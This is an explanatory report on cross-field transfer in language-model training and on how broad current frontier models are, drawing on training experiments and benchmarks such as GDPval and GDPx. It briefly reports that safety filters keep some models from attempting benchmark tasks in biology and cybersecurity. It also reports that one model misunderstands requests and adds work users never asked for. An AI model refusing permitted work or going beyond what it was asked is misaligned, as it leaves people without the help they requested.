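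Catastrophic forgetting can explain why later mathematics training damaged the model's science ability, but not why science training left earlier mathematics ability intact, or why a model trained first on science learned mathematics less well than one starting fresh. Yang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

Mixing the fields avoided most of these problems. The table below shows the results for mathematics, science and logic, with the best and worst of the six possible orders.

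| Training | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) | Logic (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each field | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The mixed model did slightly worse than the mathematics specialist but better than the specialists in the other two fields. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all 18,000 of their problems matched or beat the six specialists in their own fields. It trained on the same 3,000 problems as each specialist, plus 15,000 from the other fields, so training it took about as much computation as training all six specialists together.

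*Can One Domain Help Others?* reports a larger loss. A model trained on mathematics, programming and puzzles together scored 49.8% in mathematics, against 47.5% for the mathematics specialist, but only 49.7% on puzzles, against 62.0% for the puzzle specialist. Its programming score works out at about 74%, the same as the programming specialist's. Training on only mathematics and puzzles lowered the programming score to 45%, from the base model's 67%.

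For someone building a broad model, these results are more useful than the evidence on transfer. Adding other fields to the training data can lower a model's performance in one field, but usually by much less than leaving that field out.

### Pretraining and scientific data

The experiments so far use far less text than pretraining, which involves trillions of tokens and could have larger effects. DeepSeekMath, for example, is a programming model that was further trained on a large collection of mathematical text. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the original model after giving both the same conversational training. The mathematical training raised six of eight general scores, including one on a test of university-level science and technology, which rose from 47.5% to 54.3%.

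A second pair of models gave a weaker result. Rho-Math, which is Mistral-7B trained further on mathematical text, improved on only four of the eight tests, and its score on a common-sense test fell from 75.8% to 71.0%. Zhou and colleagues also found that mathematical web pages cover many of the same topics as the general tests, so some of the gains may come from direct training on those topics rather than from transfer.

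Training on computer code may also help a model with tasks other than programming. *CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) reports that Petty and colleagues found in 2024 that models pretrained on code do better at tasks with a strict structure and at tasks that combine simple parts into complex wholes. Programs have both properties. This makes it plausible that code improves a model's planning or logic, but gives little reason to expect better medical diagnosis.

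Bouras also describes MegaScience, a 2025 collection of 1.25 million examples from seven scientific disciplines. Models trained on it clearly outperformed the standard instruction-following versions, and larger models gained the most. This shows that one model can learn from many sciences at once. It is weak evidence that training in physics improves performance in biology, because the collection contains examples from both and may simply be better training material.

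Bouras's own experiment comes closer to separating the two. He trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B to propose scientific hypotheses from a description of earlier research. One was trained on equal numbers of biomedical and computer-science examples, and each specialist version on the same total number from a single field. The mixed version reached over 99% of the specialists' performance with half as many examples from each field.

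That result is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because the task leaves little room for the versions to differ. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model scored 0.828 with no extra training and 0.968 in its best trained version. It also went from never using the required layout to always using it, and a model can learn a layout from examples in any field.

### Learning from a teacher model

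Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answer and the teacher model then assigns a probability to every token in it. If the student gave a token probability *p*ₛ and the teacher gives it *p*ₜ, training adjusts that token's probability according to

log *p*ₜ − log *p*ₛ.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the token gets +0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write it in similar contexts. If the teacher gave it only 0.1, the figure would be −0.92, and the student would become less likely to write it.

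The experiments on transfer between fields used student models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion weights. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the same base model, students trained only on mathematics problems came close to the teacher's level in programming, and students trained on code or science came close to its level in mathematics. Problems the teacher never solved were as useful for learning mathematics as problems it always solved, so the students must have learned the teacher's general way of working rather than particular solutions.

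This kind of transfer can also do harm. One teacher model was good at mathematics but worse than its student model at science, and training the student in mathematics with this teacher lowered the student's science score.

Teachers built from a different base model than the student helped mainly with the kind of problem the student practised on. A stronger teacher from a different base could even produce a weaker student than a less capable teacher from the same base. Li and colleagues think this is because models with the same base already tend to choose similar words, so the student can move towards the teacher's behaviour as a whole. Merging weights also works best between models that started out the same.

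Developers often train a student model with several expert teacher models, sending each problem to the expert in that field. Li and colleagues found that this does not confine each teacher's influence to its own field. In one experiment, a student learned from a mathematics teacher with a different origin and a science teacher that shared the student's origin and was also very good at mathematics. The student became worse at mathematics as the mathematics teacher provided more of the training, because the science teacher provided less. Combining specialists this way can produce a broad model, but its strengths are hard to predict.

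### New skill or stored ability?

Training in one field could improve a model in another by teaching a general skill, such as checking each step of an argument, or by drawing out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. A general skill might help even in fields the model has barely read about, but gains from drawing out existing abilities will eventually stop.

The usual form of reinforcement learning in these experiments depends heavily on what the model can already do. It is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

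(*R* − mean) / standard deviation,

where *R* is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two attempts out of eight are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* reports that training on a set of hard puzzles collapsed when only a complete solution earned a reward, because the model almost never produced one. Giving partial credit for each correct cell made training workable.

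A stricter test is to reward the model for something other than being right. Cheng and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which Shao and colleagues used such "spurious rewards", including random rewards and rewards for answers known to be wrong. Qwen models still became significantly better at mathematics. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the models already had. In related experiments, training on a single example or with no correct answers also produced large gains.

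These results weaken the case for transfer into mathematics. Logic training raised the mathematics score of Yang and colleagues' model by 24 points, but random rewards might have raised it by a similar amount. A fair test would compare the logic-trained model with one trained for just as long on random rewards.

Reinforcement learning may still teach something new in less familiar fields. Researchers look for this by allowing a model many attempts at each problem. A model with a chance *p* of success on each attempt succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability

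1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 30%, the model does far better on a single attempt, though it could already solve the problem. If the untrained model fails even after many attempts and the trained one succeeds, it is more likely that the trained model has gained a new ability.

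In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning lose their advantage over untrained ones when both get many attempts, which suggests that training only makes models produce solutions they could already find more often. Cheng and colleagues found this for the 7-billion-weight model on AIME24, where the untrained model caught up at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-weight model kept its lead. Training also widened the range of zebra puzzles that models of both sizes could solve. Those models had practised on zebra puzzles, however, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can teach a skill, not that the skill transferred from another field. The untrained models also had difficulty with the answer format, which may have made them look less able than they were.

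What transfers between fields in these experiments seems to be mostly a way of working. LIMO's 817 training problems can't have taught it much about science or logic, but they were enough to make it check its work in both. That habit could help a model use what it knows about medicine or law, though it can't supply a drug interaction or a legal precedent that the model has never read about.

### Why so many Qwen models matter

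Nearly all the controlled experiments with reinforcement learning use Qwen models, and the student models in the distillation experiments are also derived from Qwen. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards worked much less well on other model families, so Qwen may be unusually easy to improve at mathematics, perhaps because its pretraining included an exceptional amount of it. A family pretrained on less mathematics and more puzzles might show the opposite pattern, improving at puzzles after training in any field but at mathematics only after training in mathematics.

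Two findings come from a wider range of models. Huan and colleagues saw the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation in several model families, although those models also differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues' results with short solutions and mathematical reading come from Mistral and DeepSeek models.

Another limitation is that the models in the controlled experiments are small. They have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, while the largest language models may have around 5 trillion. Cheng and colleagues found similar patterns of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion, which is mildly reassuring, but the larger model also seemed better at learning new solutions. Experiments on small models may therefore understate how much reinforcement learning can teach.

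The fields are also a poor sample of human disciplines. None of these experiments tested, for example, whether learning contract law helps a model design a bridge. Most of the tests have short answers that a program can mark, and some have very few questions. AIME24 has 30 problems, so with one attempt at each, a rise from 10% to 13.3% means one more correct answer.

### How models compare with people

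Some of the results resemble human learning. In Yang and colleagues' study, logic training raised the model's logic score by 77 points but its puzzle score by only three, much as chess players become far better at chess and hardly better at anything else. LIMO's improvement resembles that of students who could solve the tumour problem once they had a hint to use a story they had just read. In both cases the learner already had relevant knowledge and needed prompting to use it.

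The gains in mathematics look more like far transfer, which is rare in people. The benefits of children's music and memory training nearly disappeared when the control group did another activity. Training a language model with random rewards provides a similar comparison, and it suggests that much of the gain in mathematics would disappear too.

The comparison fails in several ways. Children in the human trials already knew how to take a test, while a base model may have to learn how to present an answer before a test can measure its knowledge. Mathematics, programming and logic are also fairly close together by human standards, since all three require exact, multi-step reasoning, so some of what looks like far transfer in models would count as near transfer in people.

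Narrow practice can also harm a model's other skills much more than a person's. People don't forget how to program after a few weeks of number games, but training on the number game Countdown lowered scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by 46 points. However, researchers can start every experiment from exactly the same weights, which they cannot do in trials with children. A difference between two trained versions therefore cannot come from differences in talent or schooling.

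Weak transfer also matters less to the developer of a language model than to a student. A student whose chess doesn't help with mathematics must find thousands of extra hours to learn it, while a developer can add mathematics problems to the training data and train the model on both subjects at once.

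## How broad are today's strongest systems?

The most direct way to test the argument's conclusion is to check whether any existing model performs at a professional level in several disciplines. The strongest candidates in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. Such models do very well on question-based tests and much less well on long assignments.

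### Exam questions

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject got about 65% right on the larger set from which these questions were drawn, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with free use of the web. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares language models, dropped the test from its index in September because the leading models' scores were too close to the maximum to tell them apart. One model can therefore match specialists in three sciences at answering exam questions, but three neighbouring sciences are a small sample of human disciplines.

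Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects, although about 41% are mathematics and only 4% engineering. One published question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An excellent biologist may not know this, so a middling score does not show that a model is worse than professionals. A high score would not show that it matches them either, because no question requires planning an experiment or dealing with a client.

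Some of the official answers were also wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined conflicted with published evidence. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders at the time, both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% on knowledge. That fits Li's finding that better training helps more with reasoning than with obscure facts.

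HLE-Diamond is one of nine tests in the company's index. The table shows the best results on six of them in October. The task counts come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 1,000 | 68% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 72% | GPT-6 Astra |
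| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific computing work | 70 | 63% | GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software in a way its maintainer would accept | 132 | 46% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete office routines in business software | 657 | 78% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents from ten fields | 100 | 33% | Muse Wonder Full |

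These percentages are not directly comparable. The physics test leaves out 30 of its original 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. A model that scores 72% on the remaining 40 would score about 84% on the full set if it still solved those 30. GDP.pdf gives no credit for an answer that misses any requirement, which partly explains why the best score on it is so low.

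A score also depends on how much computation the model may use. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the overall index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. The model's weights, and so everything it had learned, were the same at both settings.

Scores have risen since October. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an index score of 65 for Fable 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The same comparison lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, five points more than Artificial Analysis measured, so some of the apparent progress may come from differences in how people run the test.

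### Assignments

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests work products instead of answers. It covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. Taken at face value, these results would nearly establish the argument's conclusion.

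The research firm SemiAnalysis doubts that GDPval results should be taken at face value. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports two of the firm's objections. Each task's prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas finding the relevant information is a large part of most jobs. Human graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. OpenAI has since built a longer version, GDPval v2, from projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, but the test is internal, so outsiders cannot check the result.

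SemiAnalysis published its own test in November. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers eleven fields, including law, finance, biology, chip design and materials science. Tasks usually have an eight-hour limit. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the facts it needs among some 2,000 files.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that every model scored zero in law and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Opus 5.5 led in trading, hardware and chip design. It cost about $51 per task, or $430 per success. That is not much for a day of expert work, but a buyer would also have to pay someone to find out which tasks had been done correctly.

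By the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 16.4%, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report. The new leader's advantage is less broad than those totals suggest. One of the eleven fields is alignment, which here includes asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter article, quotes SemiAnalysis's scores for that field as 37.6% for Astra and 9.3% for Fable. All fields count equally, so the average over the other ten is

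(11 × 19.3 − 37.6) / 10 ≈ 17.5% for Astra and (11 × 16.4 − 9.3) / 10 ≈ 17.1% for Fable.

Outside alignment the two are practically level.

GDPx also has limits as a measure of breadth. It has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field, so a single task is worth roughly five points in its field. Law and finance give no partial credit by default, so nearly correct work can score zero. Safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, which lowers their scores for reasons other than ability. SemiAnalysis left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI to earn less there. That makes sense for investors, but GDPval, which tries to sample the whole economy, is better suited to measuring how many fields one model can master. The 14 firms that supplied the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI companies. If models are trained on similar tasks,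 future scores will rise faster than the models' ability to do unfamiliar work.

Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the institute expects of its employees, although two of the six were at the top of its general ranking of models. The result reflects one employer's idea of acceptable work, but it agrees with GDPx. On present evidence, the leading models have the knowledge of many professions and can do many short tasks in them to a professional standard, but they cannot yet be trusted with a professional's full day of work.

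### Is there one general ability?

Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, as people do. Several researchers have therefore looked for a general factor in language models, treating each model as one test-taker.

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three related factors, reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, and concluded that the models' abilities were not a single thing. The same year David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and again found a strong general factor, plus a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. The results differ partly because a leaderboard with a few similar exams can reveal fewer separate factors than a collection of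 27 tasks.

Epoch AI uses the idea to rank models that have taken different tests. Its Capabilities Index gives each model *m* an ability *Cₘ* and each test *b* a difficulty *D_b* and a slope *a_b*, then chooses them all so that the predicted scores

1 / (1 + exp(−*a_b*(*Cₘ* − *D_b*)))

come as close as possible to the real ones. If the slope is 1, a model whose ability is two units above a test's difficulty should score 88%, and one two units below should score 12%. The index assumes a single ability from the outset, so it cannot also be evidence that one exists. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for what a single number misses. He found a second pattern, in which some models did better than expected at multi-step work with tools but worse at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly.

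The correlations do not show that a model has one underlying ability. Suppose a company sells a law program and a chemistry program as one product. The two share no weights or training data, but the company doubles the budget for both every year. Over ten years their scores will rise together, and a factor analysis will yield a strong general factor, even though work on the law program never improved the chemistry program. If training budgets correlate at 0.9 with the scores in each field, that alone produces a correlation of 0.81 between the fields.

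The same explanation may apply to real language models. A developer who collects more text usually gets more on every subject, and better engineers improve the whole model. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between the general factor and the number of weights, so size accounts for only about 24% of the variation. But size is only a rough guide to how much good material a model has learned from. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement. Training experiments that change one field at a time are better evidence, and the links between fields in those experiments were much weaker than these correlations might suggest.

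A general factor also shows only which models score higher than others, not how good they are, so a set of models that were all very bad at law could still fit it perfectly. A single level of ability can produce very uneven scores across tests. In Epoch AI's formula, a model with an ability of 2 would score 88% on a test of difficulty 0 and 12% on one of difficulty 4.

The factor is less useful for predicting which of the very best models will come first on a test, because their general levels are similar and particular strengths decide the order. Six models shared the top places on the nine tests that Artificial Analysis ran in October, and the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of them despite trailing the overall leader by 12 points.

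### The uneven profile

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. It took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task. Very few people could solve the mathematics problems, while using a computer is a basic part of most office jobs. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with this mixture of strengths and gaps, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

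In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure the gaps in AI systems' abilities. They used a standard theory from psychology to divide human cognition into ten abilities and scored each out of ten, with ten representing the level of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
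| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Weighting the abilities equally is a convention, and nobody has shown that ten points of hearing matter as much to a lawyer as ten points of reading. The profile is still informative because the weakest abilities are ones almost every profession uses. A model that stores no long-term memories cannot get to know a client, except through notes that another program keeps for it.

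Reasoning about new problems has improved a great deal since GPT-5, which is now several generations old, judging by the ARC-AGI tests, which use puzzles that a model is unlikely to have seen before. Thezvi quotes a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the second version of the tests. On the third version, which consists of small games without instructions, thezvi quotes 70.3% for Astra with standard software around it and 100% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing which information stays available to the model. The gap of 30 points suggests that Astra had more trouble keeping track of a long task than working out the rules of the games.

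Open-ended research is a harder test of whether a model can do a professional's job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the one paper it attempted. The sample is only two papers, and developers have released stronger models since. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads TasteVal, a test intended to measure taste in experimental research, but thezvi cautions that the test has serious problems and that its answers may have leaked.

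Users of GPT-6.2 Astra describe a similar gap between solving problems and choosing what to do. In thezvi's collection of reactions, several people praise it for difficult proofs, while others complain that it misunderstands requests or adds work that nobody wanted. Every, a company of about 30 people that tries out new models on its own work, said that nobody on its team who tried Astra switched to it. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, who may have grown used to a competitor's model. They are still relevant because mastering a profession such as structural engineering includes working out what to build as well as calculating correctly.

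AI systems are improving quickly at physical work, though from a low level. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra raised the best score on another robotics test from 20% to 41%. On a real production line, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts for Mercedes-Benz with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is impressive for one repetitive job, but it still means about 40 mistakes in every 1,000 parts.

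### Broad models against specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a broad system to lose to specialists on the specialists' own tasks. Whether it does so varies by field.

Chess is the clearest case of a specialist system outperforming general ones. Stockfish, which only plays chess, is rated above 3,600 on computer chess rating lists, while no human has reached 2,900. When general language models played one another in a tournament in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200. Ratings from different groups of players aren't exactly comparable, but a player rated 2,400 points below an opponent would be expected to score about one point in a million games. Newer models may be much stronger than o3 and still be far weaker than Stockfish.

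Language models play chess badly mainly because they have had little training in it, rather than because a broad network lacks room for it. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network of the same general type as a language model on chess positions that Stockfish had evaluated. The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without searching through possible moves. It had 270 million weights, about 0.03% of the number in a network with a trillion.

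Predicting protein structure is similar. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shape from the chain, and it was so accurate in a 2020 international assessment that its developers later shared a Nobel prize. A language model that needs a structure would normally run a program like AlphaFold instead of writing out the position of every atom.

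A broad model can still contribute to protein structure prediction. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of a whole capsid, the protein shell that can deliver a gene therapy, and that the method accurately modelled 28 of 34 capsids. If the method relies on an existing structure predictor for the individual proteins, then the model's contribution was combining the pieces, which is a real advance but would not make it a rival to AlphaFold.

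In medicine, a general model outscored a specialised one as early as 2023. Med-PaLM 2, which Google adapted for medicine, scored 86.5% that year on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4, a general model, by changing only how they prompted it. Reading scans was harder for general models. On a 2025 test of 50 hard cases, radiologists averaged 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 only 30%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% a few months later, above the trainees but well below the radiologists.

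Finance followed the same pattern at first. In 2023 Bloomberg built a model with 50 billion weights, using financial text for about half of the training data, and GPT-4 soon beat it on several standard tests of financial language. Specialist training had not made up for the difference in scale. Neither result is much evidence of how well a model would do the whole job, which also requires consistency. An analyst's figures are of little use to an investor if some would change when she repeated the calculation and she can't say which. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of spreadsheet questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to 92.5%, depending on how often it got the other questions right.

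In law, results depend heavily on how the task is set up. On Harvey LAB-AA, where each assignment comes with a detailed brief, OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. On GDPx, where the model has to work through the files without that guidance, every model tested at launch scored zero. OpenAI also sells a version configured for lawyers, Astra for Law, which did better than the general one. Specialising therefore still helps, though in this case it meant adjusting a broad model.

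The most surprising result is in robotics, where Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, including on kinds of task it had never trained for. At least one specialist system presumably did better, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. Even so, a few years ago hardly anyone would have expected a model trained mainly on text to beat any purpose-built robot controller.

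Specialist models tend to outperform broad ones on narrow tasks that have their own kind of data, such as chess positions or protein chains. When a task depends on language and general knowledge, broad models tend to do better, because specialists are trained with less compute and so are worse at both.

A broad model can also call a specialist program when it needs one. Whether it then counts as a master of the field depends on what the field consists of. Physicians send blood to a laboratory and engineers use software to calculate stresses, but we still consider them experts because they choose the test, notice when a result makes no sense and decide what to do next. AlphaFold cannot choose a research question, so it could not be a master of structural biology on its own, but a model that used it with this kind of judgment could be.

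Chess is different because choosing the moves is the whole skill. A person who copies Stockfish's moves is cheating, however good the moves are, and a model that does the same has not mastered chess. A practical check for other fields is to give the model a faulty result from the tool it uses. If the model passes the fault on, it is only relaying the tool's output.

### Discoveries that join fields

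GDPval and GDPx assign each task to a single occupation or field, so neither shows whether a model would notice that a finding in one field answers a question in another.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a connection between two sets of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and affects how blood vessels react. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and overreacting vessels. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that it improved tolerance of cold in patients who had the syndrome without an underlying disease. Swanson, who was not a physician, had used only published facts to find what he called "undiscovered public knowledge".

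A language model is trained on far more medical papers than Swanson read. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that one of them has a cure.

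The blogger Scott Alexander later replied to Patel that people also miss connections between things they know. The fortress and tumour experiment supports him. Even so, models have read so much more than any person that they ought to have more chances to find one by luck.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave a different answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People keep thinking about old problems while they walk or wash up, whereas a model does nothing between requests. He proposed a program that repeatedly picks two ideas at random, asks a model whether they have an interesting connection, and passes the best answers to a second model for criticism. He expected this to be expensive because nearly all pairs lead nowhere.

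A million published findings form about 500 billion pairs. If one pair in a million is worth pursuing, and the critic approves all of these but also 1% of the worthless ones, it would approve 500,000 good ideas and about 5 billion bad ones, or 10,000 bad for every good one. Swanson avoided most of this problem by starting from a particular disease and asking what might relieve it. A model that began with a real question would have the same advantage, so the shortage of discoveries may have come partly from how people used the models.

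Later systems did start from questions, and people argued about whether their results were new. In 2025 Google asked its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini models, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading suggestion was that they use the tails of different viruses. A team at Imperial College London had already found this but not yet published it. Critics pointed out that an earlier paper by the team contained a large part of the answer. José Penadés, who led the team, told *New Scientist* that the facts had all been published, but in separate places. If so, the system connected published facts as Swanson did, but within a single field, microbiology.

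The same year, FutureHouse announced that Robin, another system of agents, had proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a treatment for dry macular degeneration. Others soon noted that researchers had already suggested drugs of that type for the disease. The dispute shows how hard it is to establish that a connection proposed by a model is new, since a model trained on so much text may be repeating a source its users have never seen.

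The newest claims concern mathematics and physics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and this proof was already decades old. The physics results are more relevant, but they are Anthropic's own claims about its models. According to thezvi, one problem concerns the modular bootstrap, a method for working out which quantum theories are possible, and the other concerns a transition in which a black hole forms out of hot matter. Both belong to an area where physicists have been joining gravity with quantum theory since the 1990s. Solving them takes great skill in that area, but physicists had already linked the two subjects.
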